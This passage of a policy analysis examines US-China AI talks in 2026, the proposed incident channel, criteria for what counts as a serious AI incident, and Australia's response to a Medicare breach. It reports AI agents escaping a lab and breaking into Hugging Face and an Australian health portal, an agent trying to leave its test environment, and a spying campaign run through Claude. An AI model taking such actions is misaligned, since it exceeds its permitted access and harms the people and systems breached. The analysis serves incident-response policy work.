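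China may eventually restrict its own models for domestic reasons. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, has argued, according to ChinaTalk, that China will have to see AI safety as a problem at home before it does much about it, as happened with climate policy. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, told Hendrix that a frightening new ability could persuade Beijing that fully open release was incompatible with its own rule that technology should be "secure and controllable".

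### From a trade summit to an incident channel

The two governments had talked about AI before. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was limited in scope, and no AI incident had prompted it. The table shows the main steps in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
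|---|---|
| 14–19 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces a dialogue on AI |
| 21 July | News reports say that talks are planned for September |
| 19–20 September | First exchange on AI, during trade talks in the United States |
| 24–25 September | Summit in Washington; the White House announces a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Bessent describes what the next round should do |
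| 19 November | Third summit, in Shenzhen; Trump mentions "minimum guardrails" |

After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would agree on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China announced the dialogue without giving a date, and that Washington did not at first issue a similar statement.

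China's commerce ministry confirmed that the September exchange took place at the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xinhua described the discussions as candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), diplomatic language that reveals very little.

On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). The agreement did not restrict AI development. The White House released the terms late the next evening (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also create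 a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, the first such channel for AI that they have agreed on.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials did not use it consistently. Three days later, their foreign ministry still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as did Xinhua in its report of the briefing. Since the two governments have not settled on a name for the technology, they will need some time to agree on what counts as a serious incident involving it.

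On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks so far. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing. If they did exchange testing methods, each government could start to check the other's warnings itself, which would make those warnings credible.

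It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither government appears to have announced that it did, but officials could have met quietly, since Bessent was due to travel to China for the leaders' meeting on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue.

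Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American government had announced its new restrictions on overseas chips three days earlier. Cooperation and controls therefore both advanced in the same week, although the thesis presents them as alternatives.

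### Did the incidents bring the governments together?

The breach can't have caused the decision to talk, because the leaders made that decision in May and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It probably did not bring the September meeting forward either. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Quartz (2026) described plans for September talks led by Bessent, citing a Reuters report based on five sources who knew about the plans. China expected to spend a month deciding which officials to send. Neither government seems to have called an emergency meeting when it learned of the breach.

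The trade calendar explains the timing better. The AI exchange took place during trade consultations, a finance minister led the American side, and the agreements came out of summits that also covered tariffs and farm exports. In the earlier dialogue, the National Security Council and the State Department had instead led the American side, and China had treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like past talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

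In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls the talks integral to a relationship of "strategic stability". If China values the talks mainly for their role in that relationship, it might suspend them to protest about an issue unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan.

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from general release may have mattered more than the later breach. Just before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, supported putting AI on the agenda, partly because Mythos and another American model had found weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. It argued that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same, and that people could misuse either country's models anywhere. This argument treats AI as a shared hazard, which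 fits the thesis, though trade would have brought the two presidents together anyway.

The breach may have changed what the officials discussed. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. By September, he was working on a line for reporting incidents, a sensible response to agents escaping from a leading laboratory. But the order of events is the only evidence that the breach led to this change, and the idea of such a line is much older. Players in RAND's exercise wanted one in 2025, and the 2015 cyber agreement had promised a hotline.

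Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent more than a decade on US-China cyber talks, told Hendrix in July that the two governments would not agree to anything unless a major incident forced them. He was talking mainly about open-weight models, and hoped that an attack by criminals on both countries' citizens might make an agreement possible. The September deal partly contradicts him, because the governments reached it without such an incident. But they agreed only to talk and to warn each other, which requires little of either side, so he could still be right about real limits.

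Webster was more hopeful about measures that do not depend on trust. He mentioned work by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment on "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces its own risks while staying in contact with the other. Each side would then lose little if the other failed to act, so s in the assurance game would be small.

The next few weeks may show how much the AI talks depend on trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. If officials kept the incident channel open after the truce collapsed, that would be good evidence that both governments valued the channel for its own sake.

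### What would count as a serious incident?

Bessent wants each government to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country causes a serious incident. But it is unclear from the public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require an alert and what each side would have to disclose.

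*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the 2026 paper that discusses the spying campaign run through Claude, is about the first of these gaps. Criteria of this kind replace a general word like "serious" with questions that an official can answer quickly. The International Health Regulations already work this way. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

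- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The first three questions are easy to adapt to AI. The table applies a simple version in which two yes answers require an alert. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

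| Incident | Serious harm? | Unusual? | Could cross borders? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spying campaign run through Claude, 2025 | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | No | Yes | No | No |

Other laboratories could learn from a near miss like the one in the last row, so a second, slower route for technical reports would be useful. The test would also become weaker over time, because once escapes became common they would no longer be unusual. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would then stop qualifying as the danger grew.

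Bessent's wording creates a different problem in the spying case, because it makes each country responsible for warning about its own models. In 2025 the model was American and the suspects worked for the Chinese state, so the United States would have had to warn China about a Chinese operation, which would have told the spies that Anthropic had found them. A workable rule would need an exception for deliberate attacks in which the other government is a suspect. It would also have to allow for open-weight models, because a developer that does not know who is running its model can't report what they do with it.

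The start of the 24-hour deadline also matters. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly a day after matching its records with Hugging Face's. If the 24 hours began with the match, the Chinese government could have received the alert at about the same time as the public news. A duty to report that began with reasonable suspicion would give earlier warning but also produce more false alarms, and a rival would learn something about a laboratory's private work from each one.

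The duties after an alert are harder to write, but a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. The AI equivalent would be a promise to shut down the runaway agents and preserve their logs. The two governments could also promise not to penalise each other for accidents they reported promptly, because otherwise a warning would give the rival a reason for sanctions.

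A channel between the two governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. A channel staffed by engineers might do better, since they would have technical questions to discuss before their leaders had decided how strongly to react.

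### An ally's health records

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By then the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

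This incident crossed a border and involved a public health system, and the victim's government did not know about it for about three months. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, each of these facts would have supported an accusation. Australia planned to respond by regulating the technology and showed no sign of breaking with the United States, its closest military ally.

Australia has treated a Chinese developer differently. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices because of the security risk, although no incident had occurred. This gives some support to Schneier's hypothesis, but the comparison is not quite fair. Australian officials were worried about DeepSeek in particular because Chinese law can oblige companies to hand over data to the state. Still, it suggests that a government can restrict access to a rival laboratory's products without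 any accident, even though it responds to a real accident at an ally's laboratory with new rules.

The three-month delay also suggests a limit to the channel with China. The United States and Australia already had a way to communicate, since they share some of their most sensitive intelligence. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing will work no faster than the rules that require laboratories to report to their own governments.
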